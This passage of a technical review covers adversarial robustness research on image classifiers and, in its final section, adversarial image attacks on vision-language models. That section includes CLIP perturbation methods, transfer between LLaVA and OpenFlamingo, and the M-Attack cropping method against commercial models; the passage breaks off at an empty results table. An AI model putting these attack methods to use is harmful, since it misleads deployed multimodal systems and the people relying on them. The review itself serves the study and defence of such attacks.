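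| Network | DBM, no defence | DBM, label smoothing | DBM, adversarial training | AM, no defence | AM, label smoothing | AM, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 116 | 177 | 30 |
| All-convolutional network | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 150 | 395 | 189 |
| Network in Network | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 186 | 503 | 86 |
| ResNet | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 234 | 593 | 87 |
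| DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 315 | 629 | 187 |
| WideResNet | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 417 | 587 | 365 |
| VGG | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 271 | 579 | 218 |
| CapsNet | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 97 | 100 | 54 |

Adversarial training lowered DBM for every network except CapsNet, and AM for every network except the all-convolutional one. ResNet's DBM fell from 0.63 to 0.43. A network that always answers with full confidence would show about the same drop if its answers shifted from a 73–27 split between two classes to a 90–10 split. Label smoothing also lowered DBM for seven networks but raised AM for all eight.

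The other four defences were feature squeezing, spatial smoothing, thermometer encoding and adding Gaussian noise to the training images. They lowered DBM by a statistically significant amount in only one of 32 comparisons, LeNet with spatial smoothing. Kotyan and colleagues conclude that defences "in general" improve the scores, but for DBM this is true of only two of the six.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke, gave a result more favourable to the test. The encoding raised AM for all eight networks and did not significantly lower DBM for any. In this case, Raw Zero-Shot distinguished a broken defence from a working one without attacking either.

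### Altering the image or the training set

Perturbation testing and Raw Zero-Shot both give a network inputs its training did not prepare it for, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Perturbation test | Raw Zero-Shot |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher alters | Each test image, within a budget ε | The training set, by removing a class |
| Test images | Known classes | The removed class only |
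| What the researcher measures | Whether the answer is still correct | How the soft labels are spread, and how far they differ from a standard network's |
| Main source of error | An attack that is too weak | Which classes happen to remain |
| Training needed for ten classes | One network | Ten networks, and an eleventh for AM |
| Computation per test image | Many gradients or queries | One forward pass per network |

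Raw Zero-Shot needs no attack, norm or budget, so a defence can't pass it by hiding its gradient. But the number of training runs grows with the number of classes. The twelve networks in the study required 120 runs, each with one class left out. The full ImageNet dataset would require 1,000 runs for each network, and testing adversarial training would mean repeating that computationally intensive process in every run.

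A company can run a perturbation test on the exact network it plans to use, but Raw Zero-Shot tests other networks with the same design and training method, so it can't find the images on which the finished network fails. It also doesn't measure robust accuracy, and no DBM score guarantees that a network will still classify an image correctly after an attack.

Kotyan and colleagues suggest that both tests expose the same weakness, which they call dataset bias. A network learns to separate its training classes in the kind of images it was trained on, and that separation may fail when the input comes from a new class or an attacker perturbs it. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it by changing the bias itself, for example by training the same network on more and less varied datasets and checking whether DBM and robust accuracy change together. As it stands, the hypothesis is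 hard to refute, because almost any failure outside the training data would fit it.

### Checking the link with attacks

Within each network, Kotyan and colleagues tested whether a class's DBM and AM correlated with the average L2 size of the changes that an attack made to its images. They calculated each correlation across the ten classes and took a larger change to mean that a class was harder to attack. If classes with more consistent soft labels are more robust, DBM should correlate negatively with the size of the change. Twelve networks and five attacks give 60 correlations for each metric.

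The counts and comparisons in the rest of this discussion are calculations from the published tables, and Kotyan and colleagues do not report them.

All 60 correlations for DBM are negative, as the hypothesis predicts. However, each uses only ten classes, so it has to be stronger than about −0.63 to have a p-value below 0.05. Only 11 are, and chance alone would produce about three. The 11 are also not independent, since five come from WideResNet and six come from two nearly identical attacks, PGD and the basic iterative method. Even ResNet's correlation of −0.76 under PGD, one of the strongest, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.25 to −0.94.

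The size of the change is also a doubtful measure of robustness for those two attacks, because they keep the change within a fixed L∞ limit and do not search for the smallest one that succeeds. DeepFool and NewtonFool do search for small changes, but only 2 of their 24 correlations with DBM have a p-value below 0.05, both for WideResNet.

AM has stronger correlations, and 36 of the 60 have p-values below 0.05. All 36 are positive, meaning that images from classes with a higher AM tended to need larger changes to fool the network, although Kotyan and colleagues treat a low AM as better. This may be because a class with unusual features is both hard to describe as a mixture of other classes and far from them, so an attacker has to change its images more. In their conclusion about attacks, Kotyan and colleagues mention only DBM, the metric with the weaker correlations.

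These correlations compare classes within a network, but the claim that networks with better scores are more robust requires a comparison between networks. For most designs, that comparison suggests the opposite. In Kotyan and Vargas's L0 and L∞ tests, LeNet was the least robust of seven CIFAR-10 networks, yet it has the second-best score on both Raw Zero-Shot metrics. Excluding CapsNet, the all-convolutional network was the most robust, but it ties with ResNet for the worst DBM. The two studies may not have used identical trained networks, but differences in training would have to be large to reverse the order.

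DBM can also fall without any change in what a network has learned. Suppose a network produces logits of (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) for two panda images. At the usual softmax temperature of 1, DBM is 0.69. Raising the temperature to 10 makes the soft labels more even and reduces DBM to 0.13. The network's answers and decision boundaries stay the same, so it is exactly as easy to fool as before.

Label smoothing makes soft labels more even by design. It may raise AM because it trains the standard network to spread its leftover score equally over the wrong classes, which flattens the baseline. If adversarial training also makes networks less confident, the softer outputs could explain some of its improvement in DBM. Researchers could check this by adjusting each network's temperature until all have the same average confidence, then comparing DBM again.

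An inconsistency in CapsNet's results makes the figures harder to trust. Its undefended DBM is 0.43 in the first set of results and 0.10 in the comparison of defences, although its AM is 97 in both. The other seven networks' DBMs differ by at most 0.03 between the two. Whether the defences helped CapsNet depends on which baseline is used, because all six gave it a DBM between 0.15 and 0.23, which is worse than 0.10 but better than 0.43.

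The AM scores for CIFAR-10 also changed between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, label smoothing and thermometer encoding generally brought networks closer to the AM baseline, but in the published scores they moved networks further away. Yet the correlations between AM and the attacks are the same in both versions to two decimal places. This could happen if every undefended score had changed by the same factor, but the published paper does not explain the difference.

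### Attacking a capsule network directly

Kotyan and colleagues believe that CapsNet's good scores may come from its dynamic routing, and call for closer study of capsule networks. A capsule is a group of values that the network treats as a vector. The vector's length represents how likely it is that something is present in the image. Each early capsule multiplies its vector by learned matrices to produce one "vote" for each class, which is also a vector. Routing combines the votes for a class in repeated rounds:

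1. Add up the votes, each multiplied by a weight.
2. Shrink the result to a length below 1.
3. Give more weight to votes that point in the same direction as the result, and start again.

After a few rounds, votes that disagree with the majority receive little weight. The length of the final vector is the score for the class.

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, tested whether this design resists attack. They built a CapsNet on top of a ResNet-18 and compared it with an ordinary ResNet-18. A standard attack follows the gradient back from the final scores through all the rounds of routing. Their vote attack skips the routing and raises the loss on the unweighted average of the votes. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of about 8/255, or an L2 budget of 1 for the Carlini and Wagner attack.

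| Test | ResNet-18 | CapsNet, standard attack | CapsNet, vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.6% | 44.55% | 26.21% |
| PGD | 0% | 17.3% | 4.83% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.24% | 18.91% | 6.66% |
| PGD, after adversarial training | 43.91% | 45.49% | 43.65% |

Without a defence, CapsNet seemed much more robust than ResNet until the attack bypassed the routing. Gu and colleagues suspect that routing hides the gradient, as several broken defences did. After adversarial training, the two networks were about equally robust on CIFAR-10, but CapsNet had lower clean accuracy, 75.0 per cent compared with 79.45. On a dataset of house numbers, adversarially trained CapsNet had 30.44 per cent robust accuracy under the vote attack, compared with 36.05 for ResNet.

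CapsNet kept a small lead without adversarial training, but Gu and colleagues declined to call it more robust. It has more parameters than the ResNet, and they expect that better attacks could lower its accuracy further.

They also broke a detector that relies on capsules. During training, a CapsNet learns to rebuild the input image from the vector for its class. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the input, the detector rejects the input as adversarial. On Fashion-MNIST, the threshold was set to reject 5 per cent of ordinary images. A vote attack that also reduced the rebuilding error fooled the network undetected on 86.1 per cent of images. The same attack through the routing succeeded on 78.2 per cent.

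These results weaken the connection between CapsNet's DBM and its robustness. The Raw Zero-Shot study used gradient-based attacks, which may not have worked well against CapsNet's routing. In the preprint, NewtonFool changed CapsNet's images by an average L2 distance of 1,681 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 77 or less for the other seven CIFAR-10 networks. NewtonFool is meant to make small changes, so it probably wasn't working properly on CapsNet.

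Routing may not help with natural changes to images either. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) tested the effects of the five main differences between a CapsNet and a convolutional network separately. Their tests covered shifted or otherwise transformed images, overlapping digits, and whether the network's internal values had a clear meaning, but not adversarial attacks. They found that dynamic routing could reduce robustness, that some other components increased it, and that simple convolutional networks could outperform CapsNet. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites later work in which every routing method proposed by then did worse than uniform or random routing. CapsNet may still handle unfamiliar classes more consistently than other networks, but it is doubtful that routing is the reason.

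### The group's later measurements

No independent group appears to have repeated the Raw Zero-Shot test. Some of its creators later studied how networks arrange the classes they do know. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) introduced the k\* value in *k\* Distribution*. For each test image, they rank the other images by how closely the network's internal values for them match those for the test image. The k\* value is the rank of the first image from another class. If a cat's three nearest neighbours are cats and the fourth is a dog, its k\* value is 4.

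They divide these values by the number of images in the class and look at the distribution of the results. If most values are high, the class forms one solid cluster. If most are low, they call the class "fractured", meaning it is split into small groups with other classes between them. The table shows how many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes were fractured in the logits of three networks.

| Network | Fractured, ordinary training | Fractured, adversarial training |
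|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 935 | 975 |
| WideResNet-50 | 650 | 895 |
| Vision transformer | 652 | 823 |

Adversarial training therefore scattered the known classes more, although in the earlier study it usually made the soft labels for an unknown class more compact. The two results are compatible because they concern different images and datasets, but they count against a general claim that adversarial training makes a network group classes more tightly. k\* also avoids one weakness of DBM. Dividing all the logits by 10 lowers DBM but leaves the order of the neighbours unchanged, so softer outputs alone cannot improve k\*.

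Kotyan, Chen and Vargas (2024), in *Linking Robustness and Generalization*, applied the measure to the networks on RobustBench and reached a more favourable conclusion. Networks with higher clean and robust accuracy had less fractured classes. This study compared hardened networks with one another, whereas the 2023 comparison was between each hardened network and an ordinary one. The more robust networks on RobustBench also tend to be more accurate on unaltered images, so their less fractured classes could reflect accuracy rather than robustness.

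The summary figures for CIFAR-10 are also hard to reconcile. Average skewness measures how far the k\* values lean towards the low end. By this measure, networks trained against L∞ attacks were the least fractured, at 0.38, compared with 0.72 for L2 networks and 1.76 for networks hardened against common corruptions. But the L∞ networks also had the most fractured classes, an average of 8.55 out of ten, compared with 5.63 for the L2 networks and 4.05 for those hardened against corruptions. The paper's text gives the opposite order for this count. Average skewness was above zero for every L∞ and L2 network, so even the most robust ones did not gather each class into a single cluster.

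## Whether networks hardened against perturbation do better on unseen data

Adversarial training prepares a network for small, deliberate changes to the kind of images it was trained on. In use, a network also receives images that nobody has tampered with but that differ from its training data, which is known as distribution shift. These images may be blurred or foggy, may be new photographs of familiar classes taken by other people in other places, or may show objects from classes that weren't in the training data. Someone may also retrain the network for a new task. Adversarial training helps with some of these changes and makes the network worse at handling others.

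### Noise, blur and fog

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which tests networks on ImageNet's validation images after applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include random noise, several kinds of blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital changes such as JPEG compression.

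Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet:

corruption error = network's total error over the five levels ÷ AlexNet's total error over the same levels.

ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 66 per cent on foggy images, meaning it makes about two thirds as many mistakes as AlexNet. Its average over all 15 types of corruption is 76.7 per cent. But ResNet-50 is also more accurate on unaltered images, with an error rate of 23.9 per cent compared with AlexNet's 43.5 per cent. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption caused, ResNet-50 scored 105 per cent, slightly worse than AlexNet. This means ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images because it was better at recognising objects in general, not because it coped better with corruption.

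Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that errors in random noise and adversarial errors have the same source. They reversed the calculation behind randomised smoothing. If a classifier with a flat decision boundary gets 1 per cent of an image's noisy copies wrong, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the image. For noise with a σ of 0.1, the nearest error is then at an L2 distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10, such noise typically moves an image by 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. A network that makes even rare mistakes in noise should therefore have adversarial examples close to the original image.

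Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction by using PGD to search for nearby errors. For most test images, the distance they found was close to the predicted one. One ImageNet example shows a limit of the method. A network mistook 0.1 per cent of an image's noisy copies for a miniature poodle. That error rate predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

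If the two kinds of error are linked, adversarial training should also help with corruptions. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, using the hardened network released by Mądry and colleagues. They compared it with an ordinary network and with one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severity levels.

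| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Training on noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
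| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Average of all corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training helped most with noise and glass blur, and did the most harm with fog and changed contrast. The hardened network was about 8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered images, which is enough to explain its lower accuracy on brightness changes but not on fog and contrast. At the most severe level of contrast change, its accuracy was 55.3 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent for the ordinary network. Training on random noise, which needs no attack and far less computation, did just as well on average as adversarial training.

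### Fine detail and broad patterns

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained this split by describing an image as a sum of waves. High-frequency waves carry changes from one pixel to the next, such as fine texture, while low-frequency waves carry gradual changes across the picture. Noise adds a lot of high-frequency content, and many kinds of blur remove it. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

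Yin and colleagues added waves of equal L2 norm, one at a time, to CIFAR-10 images and recorded how often an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one misclassified the results. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. With random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training seems to make a network ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, so it has less information to use when fog hides those patterns.

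Frequency is not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency noise with the same average frequency content as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. Fog has a structure that random noise lacks, and resistance to the noise did not carry over to fog. AutoAugment, which alters training images in many different ways, worked better and improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

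ImageNet-C doesn't cover every natural change either. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it contains no rotated, shifted or partly covered images. JPEG compression can also affect results on ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noise, and it correctly classified 57 per cent of images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, but only 10 per cent of the published versions of the same images, which had been compressed as JPEGs.

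### Corruptions as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence also test it on corrupted images, partly because this is much easier than finding the worst perturbation. They tested several broken ImageNet defences, including random resizing and total variance minimisation, on images with Gaussian noise, and none improved accuracy. This test would have raised doubts about the defences before anyone designed an adaptive attack.

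A network that resists adversarial attacks does not always cope better with other changes to an image, and one that copes better with those changes does not always resist attacks. Adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits for an image and its adversarial version, failed against later attacks. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it made a network's answers 41 per cent less likely to change between successive frames of a slowly altered image. Mądry and colleagues' hardened MNIST network resists small L∞ perturbations, but in Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.3 it achieved 78.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to turn each grey value into black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

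### New photographs of known classes

Corruptions are still artificial changes to existing test images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to such changes carries over to new, unmodified photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet networks, 86 of them built or trained to be robust, under 213 conditions. One of the main tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure used for the original test set. People do about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original, but every ordinary network did worse.

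Accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly for the 78 ordinary networks. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a network rises above this trend:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy the trend predicts.

They also measure relative robustness, the change in a network's accuracy on the new photographs after hardening. Suppose hardening lowers a network's accuracy from 76 to 60 per cent on the original test set and from 60 to 52 per cent on the new one. If ordinary networks with 60 per cent on the original set usually get 45 per cent on the new one, effective robustness is +7 points, but relative robustness is −8. The hardened network does better on the new photographs than ordinary networks that match it on the original set, but it was more accurate on both sets before hardening.

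On ImageNetV2, robustness to PGD was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness (−0.05), and robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with it (0.24). Adversarially trained networks did better on video, where the test counts a network's worst result among near-identical neighbouring frames. They also did well on ImageNet-R, a collection of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

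| Test | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (worst video frame) | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust (worst video frame) | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| ImageNet-R, one hardened network | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

The first two rows are averages over hardened networks, with relative robustness measured only on ResNet-50 designs. Neighbouring video frames differ by small changes, much as an adversarial example differs from its original, so it makes sense that training against small changes helps there, but the loss of clean accuracy outweighed the benefit. ImageNet-R is the exception, perhaps because a painting keeps an object's shape but not its fine texture. The last row describes only one network, chosen because it had the highest effective robustness on that test. All these networks predate the large sets of generated images that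 later reduced the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so newer ones might do better.

### New tasks after retraining

Many image classifiers are made by transfer learning, which means retraining an ImageNet network on a smaller dataset. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that hardened networks transferred better than standard ones on most of the twelve tasks they tried. Earlier evidence suggested the opposite, because hardened networks are usually less accurate on ImageNet and more accurate networks usually transfer better.

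They trained ordinary and hardened versions of four ResNet designs, using several L2 budgets for the hardened ones. They then retrained each network in two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they trained only a new final layer. In full-network transfer, they adjusted all the weights. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images for six of the tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Ordinary, final layer only | Hardened, final layer only | Ordinary, all weights | Hardened, all weights |
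|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| Average of all twelve tasks | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

Hardening added about 5 points on average when only the final layer was retrained, but less than 1 point when the whole network was. Most users would see the smaller gain, because retraining the whole network gives better results, though it takes more computation. Salman and colleagues also found that hardened networks were better starting points for object detectors.

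Accuracy and robustness each seem to improve transfer to new datasets. Among networks hardened with the same perturbation budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on CIFAR-10. In one network design, hardening cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.66 to 56.78 per cent but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after retraining from 96.08 to 97.27 per cent.

The largest gains came on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose tiny images have to be enlarged to fit an ImageNet network. Enlarged images contain little fine detail, so a network loses less by relying on broad patterns. The best L2 budgets for these two datasets were 3 and 1, while most other tasks worked best with budgets about ten times smaller. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images from every task to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the budget affected all the tasks in much the same way. Anyone using a hardened network for a new task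 would therefore need to search for the right budget, and a large one could hurt if the classes differ only in small details.

A hardened network can transfer well to new data yet become easier to attack, unless the retraining also includes hardening. Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, hardened a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and retrained it on CIFAR-10. When they retrained only the last block of layers on unaltered images, the network kept nearly all its resistance to perturbations made on another network. Under white-box PGD, however, no version retrained on unaltered images matched the 36.1 per cent accuracy of a network hardened on CIFAR-10 from the start. Hardening in both stages did best, scoring 5.2 points higher than that network.

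### Flagging unknown classes

A classifier should ideally flag unfamiliar objects. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) set out this problem, known as out-of-distribution detection. A simple detector uses the network's highest class probability as a confidence score and flags any image that scores below a threshold.

Researchers usually report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random image from a known class scores higher than a random image from an unknown one. Suppose three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The known image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

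An attacker can defeat such a detector without making the classifier confuse two known classes. In the example, lowering the second known image's score from 0.8 to 0.55 and raising the second unknown image's score from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces AUROC to 33 per cent, which is worse than guessing. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) showed that such attacks work on real detectors. One detector separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers quite well until perturbations pushed the scores of the known images towards 0 and those of the unknown images towards 1. The paper's remedy, ALOE, trains the detector on perturbed known and unknown images. It improved detection under attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs.

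*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) used a broader test, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the known classes and eight other datasets, including birds, flowers and handwritten digits, as the unknown ones. It compared ordinary and adversarially trained detectors on unaltered images, then used PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255 to attack the known images, the unknown images or both. Testing these attacks separately matters because a detector may resist one and not the other. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a classifier to label perturbed images of known classes correctly, but does not train it to keep its confidence low on perturbed images of anything else.

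ALOE's gains come from hardening the detector, so they don't show that a hardened classifier is better at flagging unaltered images of unknown classes. Raw Zero-Shot doesn't show this either, because a network can give an unknown class consistent soft labels and still be too confident about its images for a detector to flag them.

### Whether more data gives robustness

Conversely, training on enough varied images might make a network robust without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues found that larger and more diverse training sets were the only measure that helped with several kinds of natural shift, but the gains were small. The best network on ImageNetV2 had trained on 300 million extra images, which reduced its drop in accuracy from an expected 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same 300 million images showed no benefit. When the researchers trained on as little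 as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell, but effective robustness stayed the same.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a general trend across 36 image networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered images in six ways: random colour changes, two sets of geometric masks laid over the picture, inserted objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions and the ImageNet-R renditions. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six, it followed

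attack success rate (%) = −3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images) + 55.53.

Each tenfold increase in data lowers the rate by 3.16 points. A thousandfold increase, from 1.2 million images to 1.2 billion, would therefore lower it by about 9.5 points, from about 36 to 27 per cent.

Even that overstates the effect of data alone, because larger datasets usually go with larger networks (the correlation was 0.59 in this group). When Zimmerli and colleagues included both in one formula, a tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in network size lowered it by 12.53. At a fixed network size, a thousandfold increase in data would therefore lower the success rate by about 1.4 points.

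Individual networks differ widely from the trend. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3 per cent, where the data formula predicts about 30. According to the formula, reaching 10.3 per cent through data alone would take some 200 trillion images. The SigLIP networks used about 155 times as much data as DINOv2-G and did almost as well. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the selection of DINOv2's images, but it was also one of the largest networks they tested, and they did not vary the selection alone.

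They also trained three ResNet-50 networks on images covered by geometric masks. The networks generalised to masks with new shapes and angles, but not to masks with new colours. Six people who sorted masked images into ten classes were right more than 93 per cent of the time even with the heaviest mask, on which the best networks were less accurate.

None of the six alterations used a gradient or searched for the worst perturbation, so the formula describes resistance to unusual images rather than to an attacker who has the network's weights. Extra images have clearly raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but those networks were also trained on adversarially perturbed versions of the extra images.

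## Perturbed images against vision-language models

The image classifiers in earlier sections choose from a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model answers in free text, so it can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. A separate network, called an image encoder, usually turns the picture into numbers that a language model can process. If an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog so that the encoder represents it as a set of tools, the language model will describe tools. Several encoders are public, and perturbations made on them also mislead commercial models whose weights the attacker has never seen.

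### How CLIP matches images to text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. OpenAI trained the two encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text, so that a picture and a description of it get vectors pointing in similar directions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with those of texts such as "a photo of a cat" and picking the text with the highest cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no training on the particular classes.

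Fort (2021), in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, found that CLIP classified 87.37 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly in this way. He then treated the similarities as logits and followed the gradient towards a wrong class, as in an attack on an ordinary classifier. The wrong class typically reached a probability above 90 per cent in fewer than 100 steps.

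The errors also carried over to descriptions that the attack had not used. Fort altered a picture of an aeroplane until CLIP matched it to "frog". When he gave CLIP a second list of class names, it matched the same picture to "toad". Another picture of an aeroplane, altered to match "deer", also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers".

A simplified example with two-number vectors shows how this can happen. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1), "kitty" is (0.995, 0.1) and "hound" is (0.1, 0.995). The attack uses only the words "cat" and "dog" and moves a cat photograph's vector from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the cosine similarities.

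| | cat | dog | kitty | hound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Altered photograph | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Related words have similar vectors, so moving the image towards "dog" also moves it towards "hound". Fort concluded that the perturbation makes CLIP match the image to the broad concept, rather than just exploiting a quirk of one label. He gave examples rather than success rates, and reported that the effect was much weaker for long, vague descriptions.

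### From the encoder to a language model

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder divides the picture into patches and produces a vector for each one. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the user's question and generates an answer. It never receives the pixels, so it has no independent way to detect the encoder's mistakes.

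LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models, use the same CLIP image encoder but different language models and connecting networks. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested whether images altered within an L∞ budget of 4/255 to fool one model would also fool the other. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions of the same image and can exceed 100. Images made against OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 25.5, and images made against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. An attacker who has one model's weights can therefore seriously degrade the output of another model that shares its encoder.

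### Why perturbations transfer between networks

Transfer also happens between networks that share no weights. Szegedy and colleagues saw it on MNIST in 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to similar weights, and Ilyas and colleagues to shared non-robust features. But most of these early successes were untargeted. Getting a second network to make a specific mistake is harder, because the two networks have to use the same information in the same way.

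Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that an attack's success against other networks depends heavily on the source network, which the attacker uses to make the perturbation. They assigned each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs a random target class and altered the photographs using ResNet-50 networks hardened by different amounts. The table shows how often other networks gave the target class when the attack had an L∞ budget of 16/255. The L2 figures are the budgets used to harden the source network.

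| Source network | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, L2 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Hardened, L2 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Hardening the source network with an L2 budget of 0.1, which is tiny for an ImageNet photograph, nearly doubled the attack's success rate on VGG16. Springer and colleagues propose that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network, whereas two ordinary networks may have few features in common. With more hardening, the source starts to ignore non-robust features that the other networks still use, so the attack no longer changes them. This would explain why success on VGG16 and DenseNet-121 fell again. Perturbations from an ordinary source failed against heavily hardened networks, but success against those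 networks rose with the source's robustness. All the source networks were ResNet-50s, so the best amount of hardening may differ for other designs.

### Commercial models in 2025

Early attempts to transfer targeted attacks to commercial vision-language models had limited success, with one attack from 2023 succeeding on 22 per cent of images against Google's Bard. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined why such attacks failed. The perturbations looked like uniform noise with no clear detail, and in about 20 per cent of responses the model described the picture vaguely, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

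Their own attack, M-Attack, starts with a source photograph x and a target photograph of something else. It uses three public CLIP encoders, E₁ to E₃, and looks for a perturbation that maximises

the average over i of cos( Eᵢ(random crop of x + δ), Eᵢ(target) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255.

At each of 300 steps, the attack randomly crops the altered image, keeping at least half of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. It then changes every value in the crop by a small amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. Without cropping, the altered image came closest to the target in the public encoders but had the lowest success rate on commercial models, apparently because the perturbation had fitted peculiarities of those encoders. Cropping forces the perturbation to resemble the target in many overlapping parts of the picture, and these details transfer better.

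A free-text description has no single correct answer, so Li and colleagues scored success in two ways. In the first, the commercial model described both the altered image and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.3 counted as a success. In the second, people listed keywords for each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o counted how many matched the description of the altered image. The table gives the results for 100 images.

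| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least half the keywords | All the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
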